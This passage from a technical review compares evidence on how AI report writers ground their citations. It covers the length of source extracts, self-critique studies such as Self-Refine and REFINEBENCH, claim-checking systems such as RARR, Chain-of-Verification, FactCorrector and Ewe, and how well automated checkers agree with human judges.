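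|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.446 | 0.438 | 0.403 |
| Retrieved | 800 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.392 |
| Retrieved | 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.581 | 0.394 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.607 | 0.396 |
| Gold | 400 | 0.367 | 0.419 | 0.625 |
| Gold | 800 | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.627 |
| Gold | 1,200 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.605 |
| Gold | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.645 | 0.604 |

Showing more of each source raised faithfulness from 0.45 to 0.58 with retrieved sources and from 0.37 to 0.58 with gold ones. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters per source. The average number of cited claims also rose, from 19.2 to 20.7 with retrieved sources and from 14.7 to 18.0 with gold ones, so the gain didn't come from making fewer claims.

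Source recall, by contrast, stayed near 0.40 with retrieved sources, however much text the model saw. The search found only 43% of the gold papers, and the model cited more than 90% of those, so nearly all the loss occurred before it began to write. Chaganti also multiplies faithfulness by source recall to get a combined score. This score rose from 0.18 to 0.22 as the extracts got longer, a small but statistically significant gain that came entirely from better faithfulness, although Chaganti describes it as staying near 0.22 at any length.

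With extracts of 1,500 characters, faithfulness was almost identical for gold and retrieved sources (a difference of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05). Chaganti concludes that faithfulness is limited by how much of a source the model sees, not by whether it is the right source. The second judge's scores also rose with longer extracts, but they were about 0.04 higher for gold sources. The two judges agreed on only 75% of the 9,226 claims, and Chaganti didn't check either against human readers. The evidence that longer extracts improve faithfulness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that gold and retrieved sources do equally well.

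The experiment covers one small model, one random seed and one collection of research papers. It also doesn't separate the amount of text from its position. The first 400 characters of a paper are the title and the start of the abstract, while the first 1,500 may reach into the introduction. The improvement could therefore come from seeing a particular part, such as the end of the abstract, where authors often state their results, rather than from seeing more text. Showing the model passages of different lengths from random positions would distinguish the two explanations.

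The range was also narrow, since 1,500 characters is only about 250 words. At roughly four characters per token, extracts of that length from 18 papers take up more than 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens available to the model in this set-up, so much longer extracts would probably not have fitted. Even at the top of the range, about 42% of the cited claims lacked support, and with retrieved sources 54% of the sentences had no citation.

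### Larger models and longer inputs

Chaganti argues that developers should show the model more of each source before they turn to a bigger model, but the experiment didn't include a bigger model. Model size did seem to matter when Xu and colleagues gave three models the same papers and settings on five topics. Citation support scored 3.60 with Qwen3.5-35B and 4.00 with both Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.5. Scores for attributing methods and results to the right papers were 3.60, 4.00 and 4.40, respectively. Each 0.40 gap is a difference of only two points in total across the five topics.

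Another of their ablations resembles Chaganti's experiment but uses a model about 100 times larger. Qwen3.5-397B had only titles and abstracts instead of the structured records, which draw on each paper's full text. Citation support stayed at 4.00, while technical specificity fell from 4.53 to 4.30 and research insight from 4.50 to 4.23. With little evidence, a stronger model may write vaguer claims that the evidence still supports, whereas a weak model may write claims that go beyond it. The insensitivity of the citation support score would explain its lack of change equally well.

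Giving a model more text can also make its citations worse. Chaganti cites two studies that suggest this. In *WebCiteS* (2024), citation scores fell when models received the full content of web pages instead of selected snippets. A 2026 study by Haizhou Xia found that several small models were worse at recovering the same evidence from a long input than from a compact one. Onweller and colleagues found that citation support fell as agents made more tool calls, which may be a related effect in much larger models.

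These results are compatible with Chaganti's, because a longer extract can add either the passage the writer needs or material that gets in the way. Going from 400 to 800 characters of a paper mostly adds the rest of the abstract, whereas going from a well-chosen snippet to a full web page mostly adds text unrelated to the claim. Dividing the report into sections should help because each writer has fewer sources and can see more of each one. Suppose a model works well with up to 120,000 characters of evidence and the report draws on 300 sources. A single writer can see 400 characters of each source, while ten section writers with 30 sources each can see 4,000 characters per source within the same limit. This benefit is an inference from Chaganti's experiment, which didn't involve sections.

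### What is settled before the review

The search and the choice of extracts partly determine how well grounded a draft can be before a critic reads it. In Chaganti's runs with retrieved sources, more than half of the gold papers never reached the writer. A critic that compares each claim with its cited source has no reason to notice this, because the missed papers don't appear in the draft. Source recall fell further when Chaganti tried repairing finished drafts. A critic that can run new searches may recover some of the missing papers, but it is then redoing the research. Missing some of the gold papers may not matter much, since another author writing on the same question would have cited a somewhat different set.

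A critic has a better chance of catching unsupported claims, as long as it sees more of the source than the writer did. If both see the same 400 characters, the critic can't tell an invented claim from a correct guess that the rest of the paper would confirm, and it may delete both.

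## Self-critique without outside evidence

Self-critique without outside evidence is the easiest kind of review to set up, because it needs only another prompt to the model that wrote the draft. Researchers have mostly tested it on questions with one correct answer, where they can easily count how many mistakes the review fixes and how many it introduces. Fewer tests involve long answers, and very few involve citations.

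### Self-Refine and the first objections

Madaan and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Self-Refine, in 2023. A single model does everything, with a different prompt for each step:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It gives feedback on the answer, ideally naming particular faults and how to fix them.
3. It rewrites the answer in line with the feedback.
4. It returns to step 2, until the feedback finds nothing more to fix or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

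Self-Refine raised scores on open-ended tasks such as writing dialogue, inventing acronyms, improving code and writing text that includes a required list of concepts, but it made little difference to scores on grade-school maths.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction on reasoning questions. Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but they stopped the correction loop as soon as an answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

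| Model and test | First answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

With the answer key, the loop revises only wrong answers, so it can't lower the score. Without the key, every score fell. GPT-4 answered 200 questions in each test without the key, and its score fell by four questions on common sense but by 13 in maths. GPT-3.5 did so badly on common sense because the wrong options in that test often look plausible, and a prompt to look for problems pushed the model towards one of them.

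Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt could explain some of Self-Refine's gains. In the task with required concepts, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. Self-Refine had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 in one set of published results. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the first prompt, a single pass scored 81.8, and running the Self-Refine loop on those answers lowered the score to 75.1. Likewise, the prompt for drafting a report should include any requirement that the critic will check.

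Other work from 2024 had similar results. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) repeated some of the Self-Refine experiments and found that scores for acronyms and dialogue didn't rise steadily from round to round. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available. It also raised the question of whether self-correction works better than other uses of the same computation.

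### Finding faults and fixing them

The models in those studies are now very old. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 later ones, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and include mathematics, humanities essays and questions from the California bar exam. GPT-4.1 judges each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. The models answered each problem once and could then revise up to four times.

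Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final pass rate, but it rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 percentage points, and no model gained more than 2.6. Pass rates changed far more when Lee and colleagues told the models after each turn which criteria they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4% with this feedback, compared with 20.8% without it.

A revision can fail because the model doesn't find the fault or because it can't fix it. If fixing were the main obstacle, pointing out the faults would do little good. Lee and colleagues also tried a middle course, giving two models the full checklist but no feedback on their answers. These are the pass rates after five turns:

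| Help given | Gemini 2.5 Pro (first answer: 29.5%) | Llama-3.1-70B (first answer: 4.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The full checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The criteria it missed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

In another test, the models received feedback on only half of the criteria. They dealt with most of those criteria and made little progress on the rest. Together, these results suggest that the models' main difficulty is finding faults.

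The results probably exaggerate how well the models can fix their answers. Lee and colleagues wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion can contain part of the answer. For example, a criterion might ask whether an essay says that a contract can be cancelled because one party was a minor. This tells a model that missed the point what to write, even if it could never have worked it out. The unaided models also had to guess what the checklist required, and guessing wrong is different from overlooking a false statement. Because an answer has to meet every criterion to pass, a revision that fixes three faults out of four gets no credit.

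Law was a partial exception. Unaided, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, although GPT-5 improved little. Legal essays resemble reports more than maths problems do, so self-critique may sometimes help with long text.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured the two steps separately by giving five models from 2024 and early 2025 multiple-choice questions on mathematical reasoning. The models changed their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their correct ones, so they could tell to some extent which answers were doubtful, but their accuracy stayed almost the same.

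The researchers then told each model only whether its answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected only about 17%. Guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. In this test, correcting a known error was also a serious obstacle, particularly for the weaker models.

Feedback in one study named the criterion the model had missed, while in the other it was only "incorrect", which doesn't identify the error. A comment such as "check this figure" may therefore help much less than "the source gives 12%, and the draft has 21%".

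Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also didn't benefit from reflection. They argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. That claim seems too strong, because the human annotators in the same experiment had no outside information either, and their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. Working through a problem again can reveal a mistake even without new facts.

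*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports clear gains where answers are easy to check. One test asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, which can be very hard to find but is simple to check. Reviewing its own answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no correct answer became wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

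On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, Haiku's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5% after self-correction. It changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Across the benchmark's subtasks, self-correction helped more on those where two other models had rated the answers as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

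Stav and colleagues didn't test long-form writing, but their explanation suggests that an unaided critic might catch faults in a report such as percentages that don't add up, sections that give different figures for the same quantity, and claims with no citation.

### Financial answers with citations

*FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing cited reports. Each of its 1,008 questions concerns the financial reports of two companies. The model answers in short numbered clauses, and for each clause it lists the paragraphs that support it, the code for any calculation, and any relevant financial concepts. In the version with self-feedback, the model runs its code, reviews the answer for accuracy and support, and revises it until it finds nothing to correct or reaches the limit on rounds.

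The model receives the results of its code, so its self-critique isn't entirely unaided. It also has the financial reports throughout and could compare each clause with them.

The researchers tested three small Llama models, comparing each model's own feedback with feedback from another model. The first number in each cell is an evidence score out of 100, which measures how well the cited paragraphs match those experts chose. The second is a judge's score for the answer, from 3 to 15.

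| Model | Single pass | Own feedback | Outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1 / 9.8 | 32.6 / 9.2 | 37.2 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.1 / 7.5 | 10.0 / 6.7 | 17.0 / 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.6 / 4.5 | 0.5 / 3.8 | 1.9 / 4.4 |

The paper seems to have mislabelled two of the 1B model's results in this comparison, so the first two cells for that model come from the paper's main results.

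Self-feedback made all three models worse on both measures. Outside feedback helped the 8B and 3B models, but the 1B model still cited almost none of the right paragraphs and its answers didn't improve. The 3B and 1B models received feedback from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The 8B model's feedback came from Fino1-8B, which has extra training in finance but is the same size, so a model doesn't have to be larger than the one it critiques to give useful feedback.

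Self-feedback hardly changed larger models' judge scores. GPT-4o's went from 13.7 to 13.5 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 12.0 to 12.1. Their evidence scores fell slightly, while some other models' rose. These differences may not mean much, since Mixtral-8x22B's evidence score rose by 4.9 points on one part of the dataset and fell by 9.4 on the other.

Only the code improved fairly consistently. The share of Llama-3.3-70B's code that ran successfully rose from 20% to 27%, and GPT-4o's rose from 26% to 30%. Long and colleagues attribute this to the results of running the code, which are a form of outside feedback. The study is good evidence that small models can't improve their own cited answers this way, but the finding may not apply to the models of late 2026, which are far ahead of even GPT-4o.

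### When a review does more good than harm

A review changes some claims that were wrong and some that were fine. Whether it helps overall depends partly on how many claims were wrong to begin with. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, makes this clearer. Let

- $p$ be the share of claims in the draft that are unsupported,
- $d$ the share of unsupported claims that the critic detects,
- $r$ the share of detected claims that the revision repairs,
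- $f$ the share of supported claims that the critic wrongly flags, and
- $b$ the share of wrongly flagged claims that the revision damages.

The review then helps when

$$p \cdot d \cdot r > (1-p) \cdot f \cdot b.$$

Suppose a weak critic, with $d = 0.2$, $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, reviews a draft with 100 claims. If 30 claims are bad, the revision repairs 4.8 of them and damages 3.5 of the other 70, a net gain of 1.3. If only five are bad, it repairs 0.8 and damages 4.75, a net loss of 3.95. A better critic, with $d = 0.7$ and $f = 0.05$, produces a net gain of 15.05 claims in the draft with 30 bad claims and about 0.4 in the draft with five.

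Solving for the break-even point gives

$$p^* = \frac{f b}{d r + f b},$$

which is about 24% for the weak critic and 4% for the better one. As first drafts improve, a review stage that used to help can start doing harm, even if the critic is as good as before. The model leaves out a lot, of course. It treats all claims as equally important and ignores any new unsupported claims that the revision adds.

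*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to real data from 29 open-weight models, with a recovery rate in place of $d \cdot r$ and a harm rate in place of $f \cdot b$. Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no reading questions both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model made 19% of its correct answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were correct. The 70B model made only 5% of its correct answers wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were correct.

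The 8B model's starting score is far below what it usually gets on this test. Perhaps the first prompt gave it little room to reason. If so, some of the gain has the same cause that Huang and colleagues identified in Self-Refine. Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Zhang also compared five revision prompts on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy, the neutral prompt by the least.

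Realistic values for a document are harder to find. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (technical documents, presentation scripts and code). In a single review of each, Claude Opus 4.6 found an average of 1.4 of the five errors (28%) and reported 4.2 other problems. It caught half of the factual errors but only a fifth of the omissions.

If a revision repaired 80% of the errors found, it would fix about 1.1 per piece. It would do as much harm as good if about 27% of the changes it made in response to the other 4.2 comments introduced an error. Some of those comments may have identified real faults other than the planted ones, so the number of false alarms could be lower.

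Detection also depends on the prompt and the length of the text. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58% of its own false sentences when it reasoned step by step and 22% when it didn't. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that Llama models were moderately good at judging their own short answers but much worse with long text. Detection rates measured on short questions therefore probably overstate how well models detect their errors in reports.

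### Why a model misses its own errors

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it judges its own work less critically. Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message evidently knows enough to correct it.

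Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the success rate at correcting an error averaged 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average gap by 89%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, since the example conversations usually used for training almost never show a speaker correcting a mistake, while the data for training reasoning models contains many such corrections.

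But the models could recognize most of the planted errors. When Tsui attributed models' own errors to the user, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Some of the remaining errors may have been too hard to spot, but a lack of knowledge would explain many of them. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will put that date in the draft and miss the error on review.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. The gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when the judge came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The gains shrank as the solver's and judge's solutions became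 more alike. Similar models may have the same gaps in their knowledge, or they may favour reasoning that resembles their own, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Reasoning models may also gain little from reviewing their finished answers because they already check their work while solving the problem, and the errors that remain are the ones those checks missed. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

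Hiding the draft's origin doesn't seem to help much. Song compared a review in the session that produced the work with one in a new session that contained only the work. On a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were correct, the new session got 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the new session, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unreliable records.

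Correct knowledge can also mislead a critic that is checking citations. Suppose a model states a true fact it learned in training and cites a page that doesn't mention it. When the model reviews the draft, it judges the fact to be true and leaves the sentence alone. A different model with the same knowledge would probably make the same mistake unless it opened the page.

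## Checking each claim against its sources

Evidence-based critique is designed to catch the citation errors that a model overlooks when it relies on its own knowledge. Most versions follow four steps:

1. A model splits the draft into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the drug.
2. The system fetches evidence for each claim, either from the page that the draft cites or from a new search.
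3. A checker decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. The critic returns the claims that failed, with the passages that conflict with them, and a model edits the draft.

Reading the cited page in step 2 tests whether it supports the claim, while running a new search instead tests whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* keeps these two verdicts separate.

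### One claim from start to finish

The system RARR (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) learns these steps from worked examples in its prompts. One example starts with a short passage about the nose. According to the passage, the nose switches between nostrils, about every 45 minutes during sleep, to prevent a build-up of mucus, and this is called the nasal cycle.

The model turns the passage into search queries, including one on how often the nostrils switch. The search finds an article citing a small 2016 study, which found that congestion changes sides about every two hours on average. The model compares this with the draft's figure of 45 minutes, detects the conflict, and revises the sentence to say that the switch happens about every two hours during sleep.

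The new number is right, but the article supports only half of the new sentence, because the excerpt gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep. This edit is an example for the model to imitate, so even people designing a checker can miss partial support.

Better feedback would point out that the article gives two hours, not 45 minutes, and doesn't mention sleep. The editor could then remove the reference to sleep or look for a study of sleeping people. A checker that answers only yes or no might pass the sentence because the number matches. If it failed the sentence, the editor wouldn't know which part to fix.

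Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can hide a gap in its support. For example, a sentence saying that the main airflow switches between nostrils about every two hours during sleep could be split into one claim about the two-hour interval and another about switching during sleep. Separate sources could support both claims without establishing how often the switch happens during sleep, so each claim needs to keep the conditions that apply to it.

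### RARR and Chain-of-Verification

RARR can start from text with no citations. For each query, it takes five pages from a Google search, cuts them into passages of up to four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage. It then checks the draft against each passage in turn and edits only where it finds a disagreement. It rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text, which limits the damage when it finds a disagreement that isn't there.

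Gao and colleagues scored RARR on attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, and on preservation. Attribution alone would reward an editor that replaced the whole draft with a retrieved page. For an original text $x$ and a revision $y$, preservation is 0 if human judges find that the revision changed the intent. Otherwise it is

$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right),$$

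where $\text{Lev}(x,y)$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns $x$ into $y$. The edit to the nose passage takes seven changes in 170 characters, so its preservation is about 96%.

The tests of RARR used answers, chains of reasoning and dialogue from PaLM, GPT-3 and LaMDA, with 150 test passages for each combination of model and dataset. RARR improved attribution significantly and preserved much more of the original text than earlier editing systems did. But these models are very old, and the passages were far shorter than a report.

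A year later, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its draft by writing and answering questions about it. In their example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. The model writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers it without seeing the draft, gets Chicago, and removes her from the list.

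Hiding the draft matters because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. The table shows results for Llama 65B on 56 questions that ask for people with a given profession born in a given city.

| Method | Precision | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt, draft visible | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
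| Answers in a separate prompt, draft hidden | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| One prompt for each answer, draft hidden | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Precision doubled, mostly because the best version removed more than three-quarters of the wrong names, though it also removed about a third of the correct ones. On 418 questions with several short answers, verification raised both precision (from 0.40 to 0.50) and recall (from 0.38 to 0.46).

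Chain-of-Verification is still unaided self-critique because all the answers come from the model's memory. It therefore can't correct a fact that the model has learned incorrectly. It differs from the fresh-session review that Song tested because the critic in that review read the work it was judging.

### FactCorrector and the VELI5 benchmark

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that weighs all the evidence together. The system searches Google for each claim and reads up to 4,000 characters from each linked page. A model then judges whether each passage entails a claim, contradicts it or is neutral, and compares the passages with one another in the same way.

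A probabilistic model combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true. Each claim starts at 0.5 and counts as true if it ends higher, false if it ends lower, and unverified if it stays at exactly 0.5, which usually means that no passage was relevant to it. The editor receives the false claims with the related passages, and the unverified claims marked for removal. The system keeps the revision only if the share of supported claims rises, and repeats the process until that share is high enough or stops rising.

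Weighing passages together should help when sources disagree, but it is expensive. Comparing 100 claims with 300 passages could take 30,000 model calls.

The researchers also built VELI5, a set of 17,522 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half are popular human answers, and half are deliberately wrong answers from Mixtral-8x22B. The table shows the share of supported claims in 200 of these answers before and after correction. In the "own knowledge" version, the model corrected the answers from memory.

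| Model | Before | Own knowledge | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Evidence added almost nothing for three of the four models. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar forum posts in training. Deliberate errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

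Evidence made more difference in other tests. FactCorrector raised the share of supported claims in biographies by ChatGPT with all four models, while correcting from memory lowered it with Granite and gpt-oss. In history answers, where about 89% of claims were already supported, FactCorrector changed that share very little, and correcting from memory made gpt-oss's answers much worse.

In another test, correcting true claims against evidence changed their meaning much less often than correcting them from memory. The test used 100 true claims, each with passages for and against it, and a separate model judged whether the "corrected" version still meant the same thing. With FactCorrector, which checks against evidence, 87% of Mixtral's versions and 78% of Granite's kept the meaning, but only 60% of Llama's did. When the models corrected from memory, the figures were 30% for Mixtral and 17%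 for the other two.

FactCorrector's factuality scores are probably inflated, because the same kind of checker, running on the same language model, both guided the corrections and graded them. In a small human evaluation of 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. That is about 1.6 claims fixed and 1.2 lost per answer. A lost claim may have been left out of the revision rather than made wrong, and the share of supported claims doesn't measure such omissions.

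### Checking while writing

If a reviewer waits for the full draft, later paragraphs may already build on an early mistake. Ewe, a system described in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), checks claims as it writes. It pauses regularly, extracts the claims from the newest sentence and compares them with Google search snippets. If a claim fails, Ewe stores the correct information in a working memory, deletes the sentence and rewrites it. In one example, the model writes that the bird-of-paradise plant prefers dry air, and the checker returns a source recommending 60% to 70% humidity.

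The memory also holds passages from a separate search, which Ewe updates as the text develops. The oldest material drops out first. Keeping too much of it made the text less accurate, probably because the model was still attending to passages about earlier sentences.

The researchers compared Ewe with other methods on four sets of prompts, using Llama-3.1-70B. The scores combine the share of claims that search results support with the number of supported claims, so very short answers score badly.

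| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification with retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Much of Ewe's advantage over the model alone comes from ordinary retrieval, which gives the model ten passages before it writes. Ewe adds another 0.9 to 5.9 points over ordinary retrieval, but only 0.8 to 1.6 with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Chain-of-Verification did worse than ordinary retrieval even when it could search, because it tended to produce shorter answers with fewer facts. In GPT-4o's ratings, Ewe's answers were about as helpful as the base model's, while those from the other methods were usually less helpful.

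Ewe's evaluation is circular in the same way as FactCorrector's, because the checker that guides the writing also scores it. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the checker's verdicts with human ones, and the two agreed about as well on Ewe's sentences as on those written with ordinary retrieval. This suggests that Ewe isn't just producing sentences the checker wrongly accepts, but the comparison rests on only 95 usable human judgments.

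A report writer could use the same method with its collected sources in place of Google snippets. It would still need a later review to catch problems that span several sections, such as contradictions.

### Several models and several rounds

In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested detection, critique and refinement separately. Detection finds sentences that the source doesn't support, critique explains the error and suggests a fix, and refinement rewrites the text. For each task, they compared GPT-4o alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, two copies of the same model, and the two models together.

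Using different models improved the detection of unsupported sentences. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50%. Human annotators labeled the sentences, which came from summaries of broadcast interviews (MediaSum) and council meetings (MeetingBank).

| Detector | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
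|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (small entailment model) | 72.8 | 69.8 |
| AlignScore (small entailment model) | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Two copies of Claude | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 74.3 | 80.2 |

A second copy of the same model didn't help overall. The pair of different models beat the better single model by 1.6 and 2.5 points, a modest gain for a discussion between two large models.

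In the critique test, GPT-4o judged whether a critique named the same error as a human annotator. When the models knew which sentences were faulty, they named the right error at least 95% of the time. When they relied on the detector, the rate fell to about 67% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude. When they failed to name the right error, they usually reported no error at all. As in *REFINEBENCH*, the models had more trouble finding faults than dealing with them.

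Wan and colleagues tried two ways of combining critiques. When two copies of GPT-4o wrote critiques and then chose the best one, the match rose to 69.5%. When they read each other's critiques and rewrote their own, it fell to 62.1%. For Claude, choosing made no difference and rewriting lowered the match slightly. Choosing is probably safer because a model that rewrites its critique after reading another may drop a correct objection.

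The final system used both Claude and GPT-4o for detection, two copies of Claude for critique and two copies of GPT-4o for refinement. On 100 long answers with supporting passages, it raised the MiniCheck score from 76.7 to 82.0. A single GPT-4o doing all three tasks reached 80.1, so most of the improvement came from the three-step process rather than the extra models. MiniCheck's accuracy as a detector was only about 70%, so a two-point difference between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

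Critique can also run in a loop. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) had a model score news summaries from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to their articles. If a summary scored below 5, the same model edited and rescored it, for up to five rounds. Most summaries reached a 5 within four rounds. The researchers report that faithfulness improved by about 50% between the first and last rounds.

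The critic and editor worked in separate sessions with no memory of earlier rounds. When they shared a session, the editor left many more faulty summaries unchanged. Separation seems to matter more here than in Song's test, perhaps because an editor can find a problem and still not change the text.

How much the loop improved the summaries depends on the measure. With Llama-3.3-70B, a question-answering measure of faithfulness rose from 2.43 to 3.64, but two entailment measures rose only slightly (from 0.795 to 0.803 and from 0.374 to 0.392). The paper's "editing success rate" of 98.6% counts every faulty summary that the model changed, even if the change was wrong. Llama's balanced accuracy as a critic was about 75%, so the loop could easily stop with an error remaining or edit a summary that was already faithful.

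### How reliable the checkers are

All these systems depend on the checker's verdicts. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Chaganti used two small entailment models from different families as judges, and they agreed on 74.9% of the 9,226 cited claims. Each labeled about half the claims as supported, so they would have agreed on about half by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50.

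Their overall support rates were 51% and 52%, even though they disagreed on more than 2,300 individual claims, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. *LLMpedia* (2026) found something similar when an expert reviewed a model's verdicts. A checker can therefore be accurate enough to compare two systems but not to decide which sentences to edit.

The support rate also depends on the cut-off. An entailment model gives a probability, and Chaganti counted a claim as supported if that probability was 0.5 or above. For retrieved sources with 1,500 characters shown, lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raised the support rate from 58% to 67%, and raising it to 0.7 lowered the rate to 49%. An editor would have to address about half of the claims at the strictest cut-off, compared with a third at the loosest.

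Several studies from 2026 compare prompted models with people. *Verifiable by Construction* covers medical claims paired with word-for-word quotes. *Verified Misguidance* sorts citation failures in AI search into types, and *LegalCiteTrust* grades citations in Chinese legal reports. *GANDR* assigns one of four verdicts to claims in legal answers.

| Study | Compared with | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Each of two annotators | 0.81 and 0.86 |
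| *Verified Misguidance* | Majority of three annotators | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | One expert | 0.82 |
| *GANDR* | Labels that two annotators agreed on | 0.28 |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the gap between the two studies of individual claims is informative. In the medical study, the checker only had to read a short quote, and it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. In *GANDR*, the annotators agreed with each other well (0.85), so the task wasn't too subjective to judge consistently. The checker often recognized that a claim lacked support but chose the wrong kind of failure. The annotators agreed with only 15 of the 35 "miscited" labels it gave.

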